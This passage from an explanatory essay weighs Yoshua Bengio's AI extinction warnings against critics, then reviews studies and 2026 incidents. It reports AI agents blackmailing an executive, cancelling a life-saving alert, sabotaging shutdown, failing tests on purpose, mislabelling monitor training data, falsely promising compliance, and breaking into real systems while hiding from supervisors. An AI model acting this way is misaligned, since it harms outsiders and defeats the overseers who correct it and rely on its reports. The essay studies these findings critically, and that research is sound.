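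Kapoor and colleagues also offer evidence on whether AI can already do the research Bengio worries about. They distinguish tasks with easily verified answers from open-ended ones, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. Mathematical proofs are easy to verify because a computer can check each step, so results like OpenAI's in September are compatible with their view. Choosing a worthwhile question, running a long, messy project and judging the outcome are open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents.

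The tests are better evidence than a general claim that machines can't reason, and the three plan to repeat them with newer models. But the results so far show only that the agents could not yet produce good papers by themselves. AI could still speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments for human scientists. Many questions in AI research also have answers that are easy to check, such as whether a change to the training method raises a model's score.

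### Replies to the September warnings

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who supervised Bengio's postdoctoral work at MIT, is one of the few sceptics to discuss Bengio by name. Jordan now works at Inria, a French research institute. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview published in the French newspaper Libération on 4 October 2026, Cerf (2026) asked him why Hinton and Bengio were amplifying warnings about extinction.

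Jordan criticised Hinton's reasoning but gave no argument against Bengio's. "Yoshua is a little different," he said, because Bengio "takes action" and works directly on safety. In Jordan's account, Hinton believes that scientists understand the brain, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then make many copies that combine what they learn until they become superintelligent. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan said. That goes too far, because companies already train a single model on thousands of machines at once and merge what each has learned. Whether this leads to superintelligence is a separate question, and Jordan didn't explain why it couldn't.

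He called superintelligence "not absurd" but a science-fiction term, so he seems to doubt it is realistic without ruling it out. Like LeCun, he blamed the Hugging Face incident on bad engineering. He said chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong. This is a good criticism of OpenAI, but it also supports Bengio's case for outside checks, because chemical companies work under safety rules that others enforce.

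Edwar Davila Montenegro, a physicist, was responding to Jacob Coxon's warning rather than Bengio's, and he objected only to Coxon's date. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) sees good reasons to investigate catastrophic risks but no basis for presenting extinction within four years as established science. He argues that even if AI has dangerous abilities by 2030, it takes separate arguments to show that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then kill everyone by the same year, all of which Bengio could accept.

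## Critics who say extinction warnings mislead or distract

People can object to the effects of extinction warnings without deciding whether superintelligence is dangerous. Critics say these warnings draw attention away from harm AI already does, advertise AI companies' products, help those companies shape the rules, and frighten people without telling them what to do.

Nearly all the recent criticism was a response to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 or to the company heads who called for a slowdown that week. None of it was a response to the May story or to Bengio's October interview. Criticism of a company that is about to sell shares may not apply to Bengio, a professor who runs a nonprofit laboratory.

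### Present harms

The best-known critics of this kind are the former Google computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, Hanna and Bender urged people to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the essay for the view that speculation about future AI diverts attention from demonstrated harms, and that this diversion suits technology companies.

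Nature's editors made a similar criticism that year. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Britain's House of Lords later said apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the Lords' position and objects more sharply, on behalf of poorer countries, that rich countries worry about future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

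Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he feared AI more than climate change. He replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. If risks are ranked by their worst imaginable outcome, extinction, however unlikely, always ranks above lesser harms.

In September 2026 the Intercept columnist Natasha Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that company heads' talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms (Lennard, 2026). She found the timing suspicious, because Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Musk spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

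*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques one version of the distraction argument, in which extinction talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the link between extinction talk and investment, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. It adds that even if the talk did bring in money, it would not follow that anyone cared less about bias or lost jobs. But the paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

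### The experiments on distraction

Critics argue in part that people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about AI's present problems or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

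The table gives the changes in ratings that Hoes and Gilardi attribute to the extinction headlines. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the fact that some results will look significant by chance in so many tests. An asterisk marks the results that remained significant after the correction.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (1–5 scale) | – | +0.25* (1–5 scale); +0.31 (1–10 scale) |
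| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* (1–5 scale) | – | +0.12 (1–5 scale); +0.14 (1–10 scale) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1–10 scale) | +0.07 (1–10 scale) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1–10 scale) | +0.11 (1–10 scale) |

The extinction headlines made people slightly more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. In Study 1, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, contrary to the claim that such warnings distract from those harms. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

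Only one result favours the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, a fall of 0.42. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05, and did not reappear in the larger Study 3, so it may have been chance.

The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. Reading five headlines in a survey is much weaker exposure than months of news coverage. Respondents can also rate every risk as worrying, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

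*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide documented harms. Lennard and Gebru also make this complaint about institutions, which experiments with headlines cannot settle.

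Weeks of talk about extinction during the September panic barely changed the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The polling is a rough check on public opinion outside an experiment.

This criticism applies only partly to Bengio. In a September interview with AFP, he also talked about AI agents breaking into companies and machines persuading people to act against their own interests, with consequences for democracy. But the environmental impact of data centres, which matters a great deal to Gebru, does not come up in that interview.

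### Fear as advertising

Some critics think extinction warnings help AI companies sell their products. A company that says it has nearly built a machine powerful enough to kill everyone is also telling investors how advanced its technology is.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that warnings of AI doom help sell the technology. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Serazio (2026) makes a similar argument from his research on media and advertising in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Fortune published his article five months after rerunning Bengio's warning.

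Neither writer claims that the people giving the warnings must be lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mean what they say, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Coxon's assurance that his post was "not a marketing stunt" therefore doesn't rebut their criticism. Axios's observation that Hinton, Musk and others had held such views for years doesn't rebut it either, although it counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the fear for its share sale.

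It is harder to establish whether fear brings in money. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry, is sure that it does. Marcus (2026) writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that every time "Doomers" scream that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He thinks a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful. He gives no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the September panic.

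Anthropic's share sale is a better test. Its prospectus devoted 80 pages to risks and warned that its AI could end humanity, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion and that the shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November, 17% above the offer price. The warning clearly didn't frighten buyers away, but this doesn't show that it attracted them, since securities law requires companies to disclose such risks and investors also had a successful business to consider.

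Gebru's version is more about power. In her interview with Duran, she described a "coded message" from rich men who see themselves as the good guys. The message is that there will be a utopia if they control the machine and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the rhetoric to planned share sales and defence contracts, then said the companies were now using it as an excuse not to sell shares. An explanation that covers both selling and not selling is difficult to disprove, and Anthropic went ahead with its sale two weeks later. On defence contracts, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning.

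Editors at the technology site TechCrunch were divided on the question, according to 凤凰网. Kirsten Korosec suggested that companies were showing off, perhaps unintentionally, whenever they described models that break their limits. Sean O'Kane thought the summer's incidents didn't look like polished publicity, because they made the companies seem not to fully understand how their models behave. Anthony Ha pointed out that Coxon had lost his job over his opinion.

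Some of the people who warn about extinction also tried to undermine Anthropic's share offering. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, joined other signatories in attacking the company. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Their opposition suggests that they were not warning about extinction to promote the offering.

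### What Bengio has to gain

Bengio's laboratory is a nonprofit, and he has no frontier model to sell. He had been warning about extinction for two years before he founded the laboratory, so its income can't explain why he came to hold the view. Seymour complains that the companies now use the risk to justify building AI, and Bengio's criticism of them is similar.

Still, LawZero gets its money from people who believe that AI is dangerous. On 16 September the Canadian and German governments announced that they would jointly give it up to 300 million Canadian dollars, roughly seven times what the laboratory started with. Bengio had given AFP his warning about losing control the day before. A researcher who wins a large grant will naturally give interviews that week, and two governments are unlikely to have arranged such a sum in the eight days after Coxon's post, so the timing isn't sinister.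 But Bengio's public warnings and his fundraising now support each other.

Gebru's criticism applies more closely to Bengio because of LawZero's private donors. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, is among the billionaires she accuses of putting large sums into AI while warning that it may end the world. She also mentions the 2023 pause letter, which Bengio signed, as an example of the letters these men write every few years. These links show that Bengio associates with people she criticises, but they are much weaker evidence that he profits from fear, as a company with shares to sell might.

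Bengio admits that motivated cognition influenced him earlier in his career, and it could now lead him to overestimate the danger. As the founder of a safety laboratory, he might find it uncomfortable to conclude that the danger was small. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them.

The science writer Philip Ball would discount insiders altogether, arguing in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Bengio agrees that the work biases insiders, but towards optimism. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. Seymour, however, traces the basic argument to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wasn't selling an AI product, so that can't be the whole history.

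### Who writes the rules

Gebru also accuses the companies of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing how unreliable the systems are. She believes they want "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

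She had a recent example in the safety standards that President Trump and executives including Musk and Amodei had signed at the White House two days earlier. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that the standards were voluntary. A company that believes its product might kill everyone but welcomes rules it can ignore invites this suspicion. Replying to an open letter from AI companies, one critic quoted by Common Dreams said that a threat serious enough for urgent government action also warrants binding rules and independent oversight.

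Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute and once advised the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks the companies changed tactics because the public had turned against AI. She says the companies can no longer oppose every rule, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

The history supports Kak's version better than the simpler claim that big companies welcome strict rules in order to crush small competitors. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Altman had once said that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us", yet The Nation (2024) reported in August that none of the major AI companies supported the bill, and that Google and Meta had taken unusually strong positions against it. This lack of support suggests that the companies wanted either rules they had designed themselves or no rules at all.

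Bengio is closer to Gebru than to the executives on this point. He had already asked for outside checks on the companies, and in September he told AFP that AI "must be governed through institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards" and that every company must comply, particularly the American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had by then started work on their own standards body, which falls well short of what he wants. He cannot, however, stop a company from quoting his warnings to support rules that only the richest laboratories can afford to follow.

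Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the large laboratories, made a related argument on a CNBC podcast on 1 September, a week before Coxon resigned. According to 董, he told policymakers that different AI systems carry different risks, and that big technology companies pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at every kind of task, should not be the only ones shaping the rules. Regulations designed for a runaway superintelligence might require expensive tests of a program that sorts invoices. Gomez has an interest in saying so, because rules written by his rivals could hurt Cohere. But his argument is compatible with a risk of extinction, and Bengio, who thinks no single company should hold so much power, could accept most of it.

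### Fear and action

Two days after Coxon's post, the Fortune reporter Emily Forlini wrote that a friend who covers arts and culture had asked her group chat what to do about the coming apocalypse. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon gave people no answer. He named no project to shut down, proposed no law, and published no emails or examples of leaders ignoring danger. She thought he was more likely to cause anxiety than change. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

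This is a fair description of the post, although Coxon did say that private companies shouldn't decide such things alone. It is less fair to Bengio, who has asked for outside checks and a treaty and is working on a different kind of AI. But these are tasks for governments, companies and researchers. An ordinary reader of the May story would have learned that humanity might be in danger and found very little to do about it.

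Researchers who take extinction seriously have also begun to doubt that it is a good message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues want the public to demand stronger rules on AI, but in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) they argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how quickly a compounding process grows, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives.

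They tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, less than three weeks after the Journal published its interview with Bengio. The 18 messages included three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs ranked as the most compelling, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's summary says existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

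The method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them without measuring how much any of them would achieve. An extinction warning could move many people and still rank below a message about jobs. Picking a message is also much easier than signing a petition or calling a politician. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected them with political action.

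*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard in which the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction, if AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. Afterwards 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, and people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more. The results also don't show whether any of them later acted on their beliefs.

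Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children, because public pressure over everyday worries could produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. This reverses the distraction argument, since present harms would draw attention to a cause that few people would support for its own sake. Gebru might object to using present harms this way, but the plan only makes sense if some of the same rules can address both those harms and catastrophic risks.

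Their test took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to their theory, an incident that people can picture should make a warning about losing control easier to take seriously, and Coxon's post reached a very large audience less than two months after the break-in. Several employees of AI companies then endorsed Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. But they already worked in the field, and posting an opinion on X takes little effort, so it is unclear whether fear of extinction led many other people to act.

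## Do AI systems put their own preservation first?

Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that in recent experiments, AI systems that could protect their goals only by letting someone die "might choose the death of the human". LeCun thinks people with such fears are projecting human instincts onto machines, which have no evolved drive to survive. Researchers can test how existing systems behave in these situations, which is not true of most of the dispute over extinction.

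### The experiment behind the remark

Bengio did not name the experiments in his quoted remarks. He most likely meant *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in June 2025, because one of its scenarios lets a model decide whether a person dies. Another candidate is PacifAIst, a 2025 test of whether models put human survival above their own objectives. But it fits his description less well because it only has models choose from four prepared answers (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *SurvAIval*, 2026).

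Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. Each model played an email assistant at an invented firm. In the best-known scenario, it learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use the affair against him, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In the scenario closest to Bengio's remark, the executive was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most models cancelled it at least some of the time.

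The Anthropic researchers called the lethal scenario extremely contrived. They had deliberately left the models no harmless way to reach their goals, and they said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. More than a year later, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) still reports that Anthropic has not observed the blackmail in practice. Bengio represented the study fairly, since he wrote "might" and mentioned that the models had no alternative.

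It is less clear that the models were protecting themselves. Lynch and colleagues also ran versions with only one source of pressure. A threat of replacement was enough to produce harmful actions. But models also leaked confidential documents when nobody was threatening them and their goal conflicted with the company's new direction, so self-preservation can't be the whole explanation.

The models may also have been playing along with an obvious test, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it said it was being tested, Zhang and colleagues report. That counts against the idea that the model misbehaved because it thought the scenario was fictional. It also means that a model that recognises a test may look much safer than it is.

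The study shows that models can find a harmful route to a goal and take it without instructions to do so. But the 96% rate comes from one scenario that its designers built to produce this behaviour, so it is almost no help in estimating how often an assistant would blackmail someone in a real office. A few minutes of behaviour in an invented company also cannot establish that a model has a lasting drive to survive.

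### Lessons from ape research

The most thorough criticism of these experiments came a month later from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals an AI's makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

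A chimpanzee called Washoe excited ape researchers by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. They collected impressive examples like this one without working out how often apes would produce them by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then systematically recorded his own chimp, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

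Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on scheming: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that treats models as people. They point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage.

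They also argue that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look alarming. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert, then told it another was better, and it wavered between the two, nobody would call that a threat to humanity. But they think many scheming experiments have the same structure, with a shutdown order in place of the second dessert.

In a famous test, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. The models had received two conflicting instructions, and *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis that traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions. When Palisade strengthened the instruction to allow shutdown, most models sabotaged it less, but the behaviour did not disappear.

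The dessert comparison fits the blackmail study less well. Wavering between desserts harms nobody and breaks no rule, but some models blackmailed the executive even after Lynch and colleagues added rules against such conduct. The actor comparison is also limited, because an AI agent playing a gangster can do real damage when it controls real email accounts.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipated the objection that a single example is enough when the worst case is so bad. They answered that researchers still need to know whether a behaviour recurs, since a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or mistaken. They conceded that AI, unlike apes, is getting cleverer every few months, so some early publication is justified. They said they wanted better methods because they took the danger seriously.

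One of their answers looks weaker now. They argued that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to is a much smaller risk, because "if models are fully compliant, you can tell them what to do". A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while acknowledging to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

### Newer models and better controls

Some newer models refuse when researchers give them Anthropic's original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage. Every model clearly refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some answers were cut off by the length limit, but they were also heading toward refusal. This is good news, although the scenarios had been public for about a year, and developers may have trained their models to handle them. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder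 and less public tests.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to test models in ordinary situations. They gave ten models seven kinds of office and computing work, such as submitting an analysis before the computer running it was due to shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions of the task. Some shortcuts kept a system running past its shutdown time, and others took another team's budget. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts.

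Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. When they blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, the rate rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When they made a permitted shortcut useless, the rate fell. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, and adding language about the agent's own existence made almost none. In most cases the model tried the official procedure first. This looks like an attempt to finish the task, and the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

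In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University addressed Bengio's question more directly. They tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. Across 6,944 runs, agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation 26.4% of the time. The rate was 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models did not always have lower rates, since Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%.

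Several features of the test raise that 26.4%. Zhang and colleagues count any action that prevents, delays or reverses the change, whatever the reason for it, and they count agents that protest before complying. Claude Haiku 5.5 often just handed the decision back to the person, which many employers would welcome. The scenarios also combine seven or eight kinds of pressure. Still, in 70% of the cases the step the person needed never happened, and in 35% the agent promised to take it and didn't, so anyone who read only the conversation would have thought it had complied.

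### Survival or unfinished work

Zhang and colleagues built four pairs of scenarios to separate self-protection from other motives. The two scenarios in each pair involve the same decision but differ in who or what bears the loss.

| Decision | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Label examples used to train a lie detector | It will monitor the agent: mislabels deceptive examples in 21% | It will monitor another agent or a human: 7% |
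| Take a short knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's replacement and deletion: fails on purpose in 24% | The score has no such consequence: 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | Only the agent's own memory is at stake: resists in 10% | The memory also holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes: 54% |
| Make a cost cut | It removes the agent: resists in 51% | It removes an ordinary tool: 64% |

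The first two pairs are the best evidence so far for Bengio's side. The agents behaved worse when they were the ones affected, and no unfinished task explains the difference. The other two pairs are evidence against it. In one, agents defended a clinic's notes five times as often as their own memory, and in the other, they defended an ordinary tool at least as readily as themselves, so they were not putting their own preservation first.

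The agents gave their own fate as the reason in 37% of the self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, but the two most common ones became less frequent under different changes. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restriction, cases citing the agent's fate fell from 10% to 3% of all runs, while those citing the task stayed at 12%. When they made the work less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task fell by roughly half and the others did not change.

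Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that existential language had almost no effect, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result. But they measured whether an agent would break a rule to finish a job, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether it would carry out a decision against itself. A threat of deletion could easily matter more in the second case.

Bengio's argument also doesn't need a separate survival drive. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how a task alone can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, in what they called the off-switch game. Let $U$ be the value to a person of something a machine plans to do. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is at least as good as the other two:

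$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0)$$

A machine that is unsure whether its plan is good gains from waiting for a person's decision, because the person will stop bad plans and allow good ones. Waiting gains it nothing if it is certain the plan is good, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by disabling its off switch. Confidence in its objective is enough to create this incentive, even without a fear of death.

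The result describes an ideal decision-maker, and language models are much messier. But it shows that "it was only trying to finish its task" is less reassuring than it sounds. If the task explains most resistance to shutdown, LeCun is right that these systems lack an animal's will to live, but Bengio is also right that they may resist anyway. Confusing instructions are a more comforting explanation, since developers can write clearer ones, but Palisade's results suggest that they explain only part of the resistance.

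### The security incidents of 2026

Bengio points to the cybersecurity incidents of summer 2026 as evidence from outside the laboratory. The one he mentioned to AFP was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself disclosed, according to The Korea Times. The agents' attempts to hide what they were doing don't necessarily show self-protection, because an agent trying to complete a task has the same reason to avoid discovery.

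Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 records and the fourth while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Many of those records came from work unrelated to hacking, so four in 481 million isn't a useful failure rate.

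Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the company later walked the letter back and that Dario Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. The original explanation was partly right. A model that believes it is in a simulation and attacks what it finds there is doing roughly what it was asked to do. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't settle whether they should have noticed and stopped.

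The setup is a weaker excuse for what happened at the UK AI Security Institute, where researchers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. They asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it tried to get a real developer to approve malicious code. The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the system differed somewhat from the one ordinary users would have.

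The institute reported the incident in August, and in October it and Anthropic both published investigations of the model's behaviour. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell they were in a test.

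In all these incidents, people had set the systems a task, and the task is enough to explain the break-ins, so the incidents are poor evidence that AI puts its own preservation first. They better support a broader part of Bengio's case, that capable agents may harm outsiders and ignore limits to reach a goal. LeCun's complaint about leaky containers is also partly justified, particularly for the four Claude incidents. Better containers would have protected the victims but not changed what the agents were trying to do.

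### How close this comes to loss of control

Bengio does not claim that today's systems could take over. He chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. More than 100 experts worked on the review, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated its advisory panel. It appeared in February, three months before Fortune re-ran his warning. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cited the same conclusion and added that AI would have to get much better at planning by itself over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before humanity could lose control.

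The Safety Report left the question open for future systems. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The report also noted that models were improving at working alone and at longer tasks. Its conclusion predates the July break-in, in which agents evaded oversight for a time before OpenAI regained control of them.

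In October, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses. The reviewers gave no probability and found no study whose results clearly carry over to real use. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the cautious rating is unlikely to come from a wish to play down the danger. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the models in the newer tests.

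Uuk and colleagues also warn that evidence about the most dangerous behaviours may never get much better. Researchers cannot responsibly give an AI a real chance to let someone die, so they have to invent the situation, and critics can always object that it was artificial.

METR examined a different kind of evidence, a company's own case that its models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be capable of much covert action and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. The limitations it listed were that models might recognise tests more often than it believed and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grew.

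Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, made a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

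The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although METR says that the company removed nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions. LeCun could point out that independent evaluators who worry about misalignment still consider the present danger low. But safety that depends on limited capabilities will shrink as models improve, as Bengio has been warning.

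### Evidence that would move each side

LeCun's side would have most reason to reconsider if an agent in ordinary use acted to prevent its own replacement after it had finished its work, even though it could have objected honestly. Investigators would need to repeat the situation and show that the agent did not defend an ordinary program in the same way. Neither a conflict with its task nor a poorly secured sandbox could then explain the behaviour.

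Bengio would be most reassured if much more capable agents worked on projects for weeks and still let people switch them off halfway through, even when the work would fail without them. The 4% rate for Gemini 4 Argon is a small step in that direction. But Bengio thinks models probably know when someone is testing them, so he would need to see the same result in records of real work, where the agents had no reason to suspect a test.

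## What the ten years and the one per cent can support

Bengio's five to ten years was an estimate of when major risks would appear, not of when extinction would happen. Today's systems can't take control from people, so the timing depends on how fast their successors improve. In November 2026, one group of forecasters concluded that AI was improving much faster than they had thought.

### How soon superintelligence might arrive

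The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives new forecasts for two milestones. The first is the "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without it. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. All the authors think the first will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

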